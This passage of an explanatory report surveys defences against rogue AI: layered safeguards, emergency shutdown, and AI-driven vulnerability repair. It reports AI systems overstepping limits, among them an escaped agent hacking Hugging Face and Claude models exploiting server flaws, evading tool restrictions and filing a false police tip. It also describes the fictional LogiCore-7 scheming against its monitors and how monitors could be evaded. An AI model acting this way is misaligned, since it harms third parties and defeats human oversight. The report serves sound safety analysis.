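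Post-quantum cryptography also depends on problems being hard to solve. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK's designers withdrew it from the American standards process (Wetmore, *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, 2026).

A November result concerned the standards themselves. Two of the main ones, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are based on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The lattices they use have extra algebraic structure that makes the standards efficient, and Anthropic found a quantum attack that exploits this structure. A panel of outside cryptographers reviewed the attack in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) and concluded that, against the actual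 standards, it needs vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which are already far beyond reach. But making the keys longer would add much less security than cryptographers had believed, and the panel expects the attack to improve.

CIRG still recommends moving to the new standards, because quantum computers could break the old systems far more easily. It also encourages combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, because an attacker who has to break both gains little from one discovery about lattices.

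### Barten's objections and RAND's reply

Otto Barten, who helped classify defences by the AI they need, doubts that safeguards like these could contain a superintelligence. Many such safeguards have already failed against people. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged uranium centrifuges at an Iranian plant that had no internet connection, probably after someone carried it in on a memory stick. Even a slow communication link may carry enough words to manipulate an employee into opening a shielded room or handing over a key.

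The best-known experiment on whether an AI could persuade its guards involved only humans. In the early 2000s, Eliezer Yudkowsky played an imprisoned AI in a series of text conversations and tried to persuade volunteers to release it. He succeeded in some games and failed in others. The volunteers knew it was a game, so the results are weak evidence about how real guards would behave, but there is no obvious reason to expect a superintelligence to be less persuasive than Yudkowsky.

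Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion is uncertain and that an AI which tries it risks exposure. Defenders can make persuasion harder by requiring several people to approve an action, or by splitting a secret among them. In a simple version of secret sharing, the secret is the height at which a line crosses a graph's vertical axis, and each person gets one point on the line. Any two people can combine their points to find the line, but one point alone is compatible with any crossing height. With suitable arithmetic, more computing power doesn't help someone who has only one point, just as it doesn't help break a one-time pad. A curve can replace the line to require three or more people.

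Barten finds this part of RAND's case stronger and wants longer chains of people guarding weapons and vital infrastructure. But he objects that such upgrades take years, which may be too long if AI advances quickly. The move to post-quantum encryption suggests he is right about the pace. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that a presidential order of June 2026 gives American agencies until 2030 and 2031 to protect their most important systems, and until 2035 to finish. After the recent discoveries, Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own deadline forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. Organisations with money and expertise can evidently move faster, but a water company with 20-year-old equipment may have to replace the hardware.

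Delay is also less useful for protecting secrets than for protecting most other things. The US National Security Agency warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted data in the hope that AI will help them read it later (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). A message sent today may therefore have to withstand the AI of 2035. Someone who copies a message and works on decrypting it in private sets off no alarm, so RAND's hope of detecting the attacker applies mainly to attacks that require contact with a guarded system or person.

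Barten's hardest objection is that a superintelligence could use science that nobody has discovered yet. An engineer in 1850 who sealed a room against eavesdroppers would not have thought to block radio. Similarly, AIvan might discover physics that lets it see through the walls of the room where Alice writes, even if the one-time pad remains secure. RAND's limits also apply to particular acts, such as decrypting a message. A takeover could use nuclear weapons, poisoned water or hacked cars, and each of these needs its own safeguards.

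If hardening on this scale worked, it would protect against any AI, including one that faithfully serves a would-be dictator, or an open-weight model whose safety training someone has removed. Alignment does not offer that protection, which is why Barten thinks hardening is worth pursuing. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* asks what practical safeguards, "if any", could constrain a superintelligent system, and argues that people must develop the tools for a crisis long before it arrives.

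### The arithmetic of layers

Whether delay and detection are enough depends partly on numbers. Suppose three guards must all agree before anyone can open a vault, and an AI has a 0.1 chance of persuading each of them. If the three outcomes are independent, the chance that it persuades all three is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

Now suppose there is a 2% chance of a single cause that defeats all three guards at once, such as a forged order from a commander they all trust. The chance of failure becomes:

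0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.021

The shared cause makes failure 21 times as likely. Adding a fourth guard, or a tenth, would hardly help, because the risk can't fall below 2% while the shared cause remains. Having the guards confirm orders through separate channels would help more.

If all three guards must approve, one illness locks everyone out, so an organisation might appoint five and accept approval from any three. This is more convenient but less secure, because the AI can choose which guards to target. Its chance of persuading at least three of the five is about 0.0086, almost nine times as high as when all three guards had to approve.

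An AI may also try more than once. With 1,000 independent attempts, each with a 0.001 chance of success, it succeeds at least once with probability:

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

With the shared cause, 47 attempts are enough to reach the same 63%. An AI can run many copies of itself, so the attempts might target 1,000 similar vaults around the world. The attempts are not independent if the AI keeps returning to the same three people, who may be impossible to persuade or may become suspicious.

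Detection changes the result more than extra guards do. Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds and d the chance that a failed attempt exposes the AI. If exposure ends the contest and the AI otherwise keeps trying, its chance of eventually winning is:

W = s / (s + (1 − s)d)

| Chance that a failed attempt exposes the AI | AI wins if the guards fail independently | AI wins with the 2% shared cause |
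|---|---|---|
| 0 | certain eventually | certain eventually |
| 1% | 9% | 68% |
| 10% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 4% |

This supports RAND's reply, since modest layers become fairly strong if most failed attempts are detected. But the formula assumes that somebody can stop the AI once it is detected, and an emergency shutdown may not work. The probabilities are also invented, since nobody has measured how often a superintelligence could persuade a trained guard. If the true figure were 0.9 instead of 0.1, three independent guards would all be persuaded 73% of the time.

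### Swiss cheese and shared holes

The psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model assumes that the holes in different layers of defence rarely line up. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives an extreme example of how much this matters. If ten layers each fail with probability 0.1 and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same conditions, all ten fail together once in ten cases, and the last nine layers add no protection.

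They then examine how far this applies to alignment techniques by judging seven of them against seven conditions that might make them fail. Three cheap techniques share almost all their weaknesses. The first trains a model on human ratings of its answers, the second on ratings from another AI, and the third uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. All three could fail if a model learns early to fake good behaviour, or if judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. Growing capability could also make them fail, though in different ways. People can't accurately rate answers far beyond their own ability, while the other two techniques could fail after a sudden jump in capability that leaves the AI rater or the weaker supervisor too far behind the new model. Using all three might therefore give a company little more protection than using one.

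Other techniques differ more in how they fail. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge, which could expose a model that fakes good behaviour but would fail if the debaters colluded. Representation engineering changes the internal patterns that a model uses for concepts such as honesty. Collusion does not affect it, but a model that began deceiving its developers early in training might evade it. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on combining the two. Both could still fail if a model behaves well in training but badly in unfamiliar situations, a problem that, by their account, could defeat six of the seven techniques.

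The exception is "Scientist AI", a proposed system that explains the world and answers questions but pursues no goals. It would probably be less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so companies have a strong reason not to build it. The techniques with the fewest shared weaknesses are also the most expensive.

These judgements come from theory, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, but their practical advice is still sound. Suppose the first layer fails 10% of the time. Adding a second layer that fails 5% of the time, and only when the first also fails, leaves a 5% risk that both fail. Adding one that fails 30% of the time, but independently of the first, leaves a 3% risk, so the less reliable layer is the better addition.

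Reason's model also describes accidents, in which nobody is trying to line up the holes. A hostile AI would search for a path through every layer, and might create one, for example by corrupting software that several safeguards rely on. Failures that look independent in ordinary use may therefore happen together under attack. That possibility is a stronger reason to doubt the 0.001 in the guard example than any error in the 0.1.

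Layers multiply the attacker's difficulty only along a single route. Across several routes the risks add up, which is the point of the "single domain theorem" of Otto and SammyDMartin. If losing any one of k domains is enough for a takeover, and the defences in domain i fail with probability pᵢ, independently of the rest, the total risk is:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₖ)

If an AI could take over by breaching any one of five domains, and each has a 0.1% chance of being breached, the total risk is about 0.5%. If one domain's chance is instead 20%, the total rises to about 20% and stays there even if engineers make the other four perfect. A perfect cipher may therefore barely reduce the risk of takeover. Defenders should spend any additional money on the weakest domain that suffices for takeover, provided they can tell which one that is.

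### The LogiCore-7 scenario

Otto and SammyDMartin illustrate the more hopeful side of the Swiss cheese model with a fictional AI, LogiCore-7, which plans well, writes code and can persuade people to act against their own interests. It passes its developers' alignment tests, although its real aim is to increase its own control over the network it runs. Under commercial pressure, the developers release it.

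LogiCore-7 works extremely well. It also hides copies of itself in other systems, describing them as backups, and exploits small flaws in the control systems of partner warehouses. Routine checks miss this activity because it resembles normal work.

Two other layers catch it. A separate security agency's monitoring system detects unusual encrypted traffic between LogiCore-7's servers and the warehouses. Independent monitors of the wider AI industry notice that LogiCore-7 is using too much computing power to copy itself. Both alerts reach a crisis centre, where AI tools connect them, forecast what might happen next and help draw up a plan. Human operators then cut LogiCore-7 off from the network, patch the flaws and shut it down.

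The checks in the story are independent because the monitors belong to organisations other than the developer, and they look at traffic and computing power instead of LogiCore-7's own account of its behaviour. If the developer had run all the checks, or if every check had relied on the same logs, one deception could have defeated them all.

But the outcome depends on choices that a more capable AI might not make. LogiCore-7 is careful enough to fool its developers, yet it sends traffic that outsiders can recognise as strange. Although it can manipulate people, it never tries to manipulate the security analysts or the crisis team. It doesn't interfere with the AI tools that advise them either, which might share its weaknesses if they came from a similar model. Otto and SammyDMartin also don't explain how the operators find the hidden copies, which isolating the main servers would not remove.

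The scenario therefore illustrates well how layers of security could catch an AI still below the takeover threshold, but it offers no evidence that they would catch a superintelligence. A superintelligence might leave no anomaly recognisable to people, or might need only one short, unwatched route.

### What layered security needs, withstands and fails against

People can build layered security without AI by guarding keys, shielding rooms and requiring several signatures, although AI below takeover level could help monitor systems and repair software. A correctly used one-time pad can keep a message secret even from a superintelligence, as long as the superintelligence has only the ciphertext. For society as a whole, there is good reason to expect layers to help against AI below takeover level, but no good evidence yet that they would hold against a superintelligence. The layers fail if one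 cause defeats several of them at once, if the AI persuades enough of the people involved, or if it finds an unguarded route to takeover.

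## Stopping an AI that has spread across the internet

Detecting a hostile AI helps only if somebody can then stop it. Stopping it is fairly easy while it runs in one known building, but much harder once its copies run on thousands of computers in many countries. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines what the United States could do once an AI has spread this way. He assumes that the AI threatens humanity or the survival of the American government, and that it can keep running without human maintainers. Vermeer also co-wrote RAND's more hopeful proposal for safeguards against a superintelligence.

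Vermeer's paper covers only measures that could work worldwide and that the United States could take alone at short notice. It examines three of them: nuclear explosions in space, a shutdown of the internet, and AI built to attack the rogue AI.

### Electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear explosion at the edge of space sends out an electromagnetic pulse. The first part lasts a tiny fraction of a second and creates a voltage in any wire it crosses, which can destroy attached electronics. At 50,000 volts per metre, about the strongest field such an explosion produces, a one-centimetre wire picks up 500 volts. A slower part of the pulse can wreck power grids.

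Vermeer argues that this would be a workable defence only under four assumptions. The first is that the pulse would damage enough of the hardware the AI runs on. Buildings weaken the field, and engineers measure the effect in decibels:

field inside = field outside × 10^(−S/20)

Here S is the shielding in decibels. A windowless building with metal siding provides about 20 decibels, which cuts the field to a tenth, so the one-centimetre wire would pick up 50 volts instead of 500. Concrete and brick provide less. Large data centres may be among the better-shielded buildings, and many devices already have some protection against static electricity. Finding out how much equipment would survive would require setting off a real weapon.

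The second assumption is that the United States has enough suitable weapons and can deliver them. One explosion affects more than a million square kilometres, but the field exceeds three-quarters of its peak over only about 100,000, roughly the area of Iceland. A bigger bomb hardly helps, because the peak field stops rising above a certain explosive power. The world has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so strong coverage of a tenth of it would take:

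0.1 × 150,000,000 / 100,000 = 150 explosions

The contiguous United States alone would need between 50 and 100 explosions. They would have to be spread out in time, because each one disturbs the atmosphere that produces the next electromagnetic pulse, and nobody knows how long the gaps must be. An AI could move during those gaps. Fewer weapons would be enough to hit a known list of data centres, but copies of the AI elsewhere would survive.

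Third, the pulse would have to hurt the AI more than it hurt people. Without electricity, people would soon lose running water, hospital care and most communications, along with the computers they needed to fight what remained of the AI. If the AI had shielded robots or stored backups, it might recover first.

The last assumption is that no other nuclear power would retaliate. To Russia or China, American warheads exploding overhead would look like the start of a nuclear war. The US government could explain its intentions beforehand, but then it would no longer be acting alone at short notice. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all four assumptions would hold, especially if the pulse had to cover the world.

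### Shutting down the internet

The aim of an internet shutdown would be to stop the AI from copying itself to new computers and coordinating its existing copies. Vermeer considers three ways to shut down the internet.

Governments could attack routing, the process that directs data between networks. The internet consists of separately run networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol to exchange lists of reachable addresses with neighbouring networks. A few companies, the Tier 1 providers, run the backbone that connects the rest. If these companies all withdrew their routes at once, most of the internet would become unreachable.

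But most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and nobody publishes a complete list of them. Monitoring systems might automatically reverse such a large withdrawal. Even if it worked, smaller networks could still pass data to each other directly, and a capable AI might set up such routes itself. Another method would be to revoke the digital certificates that confirm a network's routes are genuine, but this would affect only networks that check the certificates through a security extension called BGPsec, which few have adopted.

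An AI could keep communicating without DNS, the directory of website names, by saving the numerical addresses it needed, since names exist mainly for people's convenience. DNS does look like an easier target, because twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of the directory, and nine of those organisations have their headquarters in the United States. But the root servers have nearly 2,000 copies around the world, and many other computers store recent answers, so Vermeer expects it would take about a day for most lookups to fail.

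The third approach is to disconnect the cables. Undersea cables carry more than 99% of the internet traffic between continents, and much of the traffic between networks passes through a few large exchanges, the buildings where networks connect to each other. Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchanges and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But there are more than 1,000 exchanges and over 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and large companies' private links. Vermeer considers complete physical disconnection impossible to do quickly enough to help.

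A partial shutdown of the internet could slow the AI's spread considerably while hardly affecting its ability to coordinate existing copies. A model that takes up a terabyte, like the largest open-weight models, contains 8 × 10^12 bits, so copying it over a satellite link carrying 100 million bits a second would take about 22 hours. At a tenth of that speed, copying would take nine days, but a page of instructions would still arrive in a fraction of a second.

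If the internet were shut down, people would lose card payments, many hospital systems and the remote controls of power and water networks. The shutdown wouldn't delete any copies of the AI, so people would have to organise removing the copies without the internet.

### AI that hunts the rogue AI

Deleting the copies might require other AI systems, and Vermeer describes two kinds. "Digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. A "hunter/killer" AI would break into infected computers and remove the rogue AI. Nobody has shown that either would work.

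A simple model shows how effective a hunter would have to be. Suppose the rogue AI's copies double in number each day, and at the end of the day the hunter deletes a share r of them. The number of copies then changes each day by a factor of:

2 × (1 − r)

The number of copies shrinks only if the hunter deletes more than half of them every day. If it deletes 90%, the number is multiplied by 0.2 each day, and a million copies fall to less than one after nine days. If it deletes 40%, the number grows by 20% a day. The model assumes that the hunter can reach every copy. Ten copies hidden on computers it couldn't reach could grow back to a million within 17 days of the hunter being switched off.

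To succeed, the hunter must be good at breaking into computers, able to beat an adaptable opponent, and under human control throughout. Vermeer suspects that the last two requirements conflict. A hunter that waits for human permission may lose to an AI that doesn't, but one with enough freedom to win could itself escape control. Developers could give digital vermin a kill switch, but the rogue AI might find and use it. The hunter's main advantage is that its operators could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have only the computers it could break into.

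An AI that can break into computers worldwide and defeat a takeover-level AI is probably at or near takeover level too. It would then have to be intent-aligned, or people would face two rogue AIs. The defence would therefore depend on whether an aligned AI can beat a hostile one of equal power.

Vermeer considers AI hunters relatively more likely to work than an internet shutdown or an electromagnetic pulse, and suggests combining all three. The hunters could go first, followed by the shutdown, with the pulse as a last resort. The order matters because a shutdown would cut the hunters off from many of their targets, and a pulse could destroy the data centres that gave them their advantage. Vermeer acknowledges that even the combination might fail, and therefore calls for governments to plan and coordinate before a crisis and stresses the importance of preventing one.

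### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

Officials might also lose time working out who was attacking them. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times over two months from spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours and had 11 to 14 players, who acted as senior national security officials advising the American president. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts.

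In the first of two turns, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread around the world and were taking over factories, for reasons nobody understood.

In the first turn, the best response depended on the attacker.

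| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks |

The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help in securing the world's networks. A wrong guess about whether a threat came from China or an AI could therefore start a war or give the AI more time to spread. A clever AI might even plant evidence that pointed to China.

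Players found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible. These included isolating data centres that might be compromised, better defending vital infrastructure and military communications, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they did not know which infrastructure to unplug first, or whether the government could shut down particular machines without shutting down all of them. They also wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, communications that the AI had not compromised, and a private channel to China set up in advance.

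The exercise is weak evidence about how likely such a crisis is or how it would unfold, because RAND wrote the scenario, in which the AI was everywhere by the second turn. It is more convincing about the conflict between the possible responses, which would arise in any serious attack by an unknown AI.

### Acting while the AI is still in one place

Vermeer and the players both preferred local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre or disconnecting it from outside networks. Someone with access to the building can do either without any AI. Local action also costs much less if the alarm turns out to be false. If acting costs C and would prevent a loss L, it is worthwhile when the probability that the danger is real is greater than:

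C / L

Suppose that closing one data centre for a day costs $10 million and could prevent a $10 billion disaster. Closing it is worthwhile if the chance that the danger is real exceeds 0.1%. If a worldwide internet shutdown cost $1 trillion, it would need more than a 10% chance of preventing a $10 trillion disaster to be worthwhile. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why officials could reasonably close a data centre on a suspicion too weak to justify shutting down the internet.

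The government might not manage even a local shutdown. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concluded in October that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut a rogue AI's power quickly. They would first have to find the hardware. Cutting the grid connection might then achieve nothing, because data centres have backup power, which kept them running in two recent cases when they lost grid power. If a company refused to cooperate, officials would probably have to go to court, and it is unclear which laws and institutions would apply.

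Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous AI on hardware that officials can identify. A weaker AI may not justify the disruption, and a stronger one may already have copied itself elsewhere. The company that runs the AI is much better placed to act, because it knows where its computers are and can stop them without a court order. OpenAI did this in September, when it halted work on its latest models after an agent escaped.

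### How long it takes to notice

OpenAI's monitoring alerted human reviewers to that escape within 18 minutes, but AI companies have missed other incidents for months. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Claude models acting improperly on real websites. The models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies.

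In one case, Anthropic told a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the form for tips. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026). Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not using forms in general.

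The police learned of the false tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They found it marked as spam in the website's records and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to investigators. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic says that the cases had minimal real-world effects, and a false tip is far less serious than an attempt to take over. Most of the incidents involved what it calls "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. The delay is more worrying than the act. If a rogue AI's copies doubled every day and it could find enough computers, there would be about 1,000 copies after ten days and a billion after 30. Cutting the power to one building on day 81 would not stop it.

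An earlier incident took even longer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a case from January in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems. The company's first search of its records missed the case, and staff found it in August while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. The search found no further incidents as serious as the four already known.

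People may be able to shut down a spreading AI without help from other AI, but they increasingly need AI to notice that a shutdown is necessary, because no human team could read 9.2 million transcripts in time. AI that isn't capable enough to take over can do much of this monitoring, although a more capable model might learn what the monitor looks for.

Searching old transcripts also finds incidents only after they happen. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August, describes a monitor that acts in real time. If a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This is the right kind of system for early shutdown, but it might not have stopped the false tip, because that model had permission to use the web. By the time the October report appeared, Anthropic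 had turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

### Who could order a shutdown

In July, after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, US representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI system that could cause "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. It would also require companies to report incidents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident sparks bipartisan bill* (2026).

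California published recommendations in November that include emergency shutdowns. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* counts three such proposals from California and Congress that month, none of them yet law. It criticises them for not defining what evidence would justify a shutdown and for relying on untested controls. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, adds that it remains unclear who would order a shutdown and what would be switched off.

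If the power to order a shutdown is vague, officials might hesitate in a real emergency or use it against a company they dislike. A shutdown would interrupt every business and public service that relied on the model, so McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, advises organisations to plan for one. Such plans would make officials less reluctant to act, because a false alarm would do less damage.

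Colgan and colleagues object that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop an AI and neglect how anyone would do it. It would help to hold regular drills in which a company had to find and stop every running copy of a model within a set time. But an order to a company cannot stop copies that have already escaped to other people's computers, or an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded.

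### What emergency shutdown needs, withstands and fails against

People can cut the power, disconnect networks or set off an electromagnetic pulse without using AI, although they may need AI below takeover level to warn them in time. A hunter AI would probably have to be intent-aligned and at takeover level. Local shutdown can stop an AI below takeover level, and perhaps a more capable one if people act before it has copied itself elsewhere. There is no good evidence that any existing method could stop a takeover-level AI that has already spread around the world. Emergency shutdown fails if people notice the AI too late, if they can't find all its copies, if nobody has the authority and the means to act, or if the shutdown harms people more than it harms the AI.

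## Using AI to find and repair software flaws

An AI that spreads across the internet needs computers to run on, and it would probably break into many of them through software flaws. If people repair those flaws first, the AI can break into fewer computers. The same repairs keep criminals out of hospital and bank systems, so the work is worthwhile even if no AI ever goes rogue. Using AI to find and repair flaws is also the clearest working example of a defence that uses AI too weak to take over.

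A security flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something its owner never meant to allow. Removing one takes four steps:

1. Someone finds code that looks unsafe.
2. Someone confirms that the flaw is real, usually by reproducing it, and judges how serious it is.
3. A programmer writes a fix, or patch, that removes the flaw without breaking anything else.
4. Everyone who runs the program installs the patch.

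AI has made finding flaws much faster. It also helps confirm and fix them, although people still check most of that work. Installing patches has changed least, because it has to happen on every computer that runs the program.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The American defence research agency DARPA ran a two-year competition to find out whether AI systems could do the first three steps without human help. Of 42 teams, seven reached the final in August 2025. The organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. They wrote most of the flaws for the competition so that the AI models could not have seen them in training. The systems ran by themselves for about 143 hours, and each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. A working patch earned up to six points and proof of a flaw up to two, with fewer points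 for late answers.

Together the seven systems found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). At the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. The teams submitted patches in 45 minutes on average and spent about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA then offered the finalists bonuses for using their systems on important software, and by March 2026 they had found 83 more flaws, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

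Those totals slightly overstate what the AI contributed. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, tested the same flaws with fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs until something breaks. Fuzzing alone found 34 of the 63. The finalists found 22 that it missed, mostly because they used language models that could understand the code. Reliability also affected the ranking, since the systems that came second and third both stopped working partway through the final.

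Zhang and colleagues asked two simple AI agents to fix the planted flaws, then had people review every patch that passed the automatic checks. The reviewers rejected 20 of 53 patches from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other. Some stopped a crash without removing its cause, and others changed what the program did in ways the tests didn't cover. Both agents used a model from early 2025, and newer models probably do better. But even the two top finalists got only about 80% of their patches right, so a project that accepted every patch that passed its tests would take a real risk.

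### Early access to stronger models

In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company withheld it from the public and gave it to selected defenders, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Within a month, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

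Anthropic also used its models to search open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteer maintainers. By November the models had found 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% as real. Two snapshots of Anthropic's public dashboard show that far fewer had reached the end of the process. The May figures come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) and the November figures from Anthropic (2026).

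| Flaws in open-source projects | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that were patched doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled. Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if nobody reported another flaw.

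Anthropic says maintainers take two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, but that average can include only flaws already patched. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Businesses that repair their own code have moved faster, using another Claude model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The main obstacle in open source therefore seems to be a shortage of people to check and accept repairs. Anthropic has since begun to shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and distributing the patches.

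Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck doubts some of Anthropic's numbers. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), he points out that the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws when Anthropic's detailed ledger listed only 202. Claude had also rated 91.5% of a sample of flaws as high or critical severity, while the maintainers gave that rating to 51.3%. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says that the company lowered several totals in November after finding that many reports were duplicates. These problems make the count of serious flaws unreliable, but they don't change the main pattern, which is that AI finds flaws much faster than people repair them.

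OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak, which gives approved defenders access to its models' strongest security abilities, according to SC Media. In November its GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox and suggested fixes (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*, 2026). The same model wrote 948 working exploits for flaws in Linux. OpenAI rates the model's cybersecurity abilities as Critical, the higher of the two danger levels in its safety framework. A model that can repair the best-defended software is evidently dangerous if misused, even if it is still too weak to take over.

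### Toner's adaptation buffer

Early access helps defenders only while attackers lack an equally good model. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this period an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). It begins when people can see what a new AI makes possible and ends when models with the same ability become widely available.

Toner notes that the best model of the day becomes more expensive to train every year, but matching any fixed level of ability becomes much cheaper. The second trend, which would also weaken a treaty's cap on computing power, makes her doubt that governments could keep a given hacking ability from criminals forever. She compares the attempt to controlling nuclear weapons if a bomb needed less uranium each year, until inspectors had to watch anyone who owned a large enough plot of land.

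She would rather use the buffer to prepare. In computer security, that means helping companies that run vital infrastructure improve their defences, building the best models into defensive software, and planning for recovery after a large attack. AI companies could lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases, and better forecasts would let defenders start preparing sooner.

Toner doubts that this would be enough if AI advanced so fast that several new threats arrived within a few years. She also excludes AI takeover from her argument, because people have long experience of dangerous tools but none of machines more capable than themselves. A more specific reason to exclude it is that the buffer depends on defenders getting a model before attackers do. If the attacker is a new model escaping from its developer's computers, defenders may never have used anything as good. OpenAI's unreleased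 model attacked Hugging Face in this way in July 2026.

### Whether the fixes arrive in time

For attacks by people with open-weight models, the condition for success is simple. If L is the time between defenders getting a model and the release of a comparable open-weight one, each flaw must satisfy:

time to find + time to confirm + time to fix + time to install < L

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, estimates the lag, L, at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. *Open-weight models*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put L at six to seven months in October.

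Individual models fall in the same range. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that it could also build complete attacks by itself, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but US government testers also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model in this field. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developer published its weights in November, performs about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5 from June, five months earlier, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

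Defenders can find a single flaw, patch it and get the patch installed in that time. If a maintainer takes two weeks to write the patch and users take another 45 days to install it (about as long as researchers usually wait before publishing the details), those steps take 59 days. A four-month lag then leaves two months to find and confirm the flaw.

Defenders need to patch flaws before attackers can find them, but the backlog of unpatched flaws prevents this. Around the end of August, just after GLM-5.3 came out, Anthropic's dashboard showed that 421 of 26,153 candidate flaws had been patched, or less than 2%. Nobody had reviewed most of the candidates, and many were probably minor. Still, most of the flaws that Claude had found in open-source software were almost certainly still there when attackers got a model that might find them too. Firefox's flaws were patched much faster because Mozilla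 has paid staff who could fix hundreds of them for a single release.

### When a fix reveals the flaw

A patch can help attackers. Open-source projects publish their fixes as code, and a skilled reader can often work out the flaw from the change. Until users receive the update, they are exposed to a flaw that is no longer secret. Security researchers call this period the patch gap.

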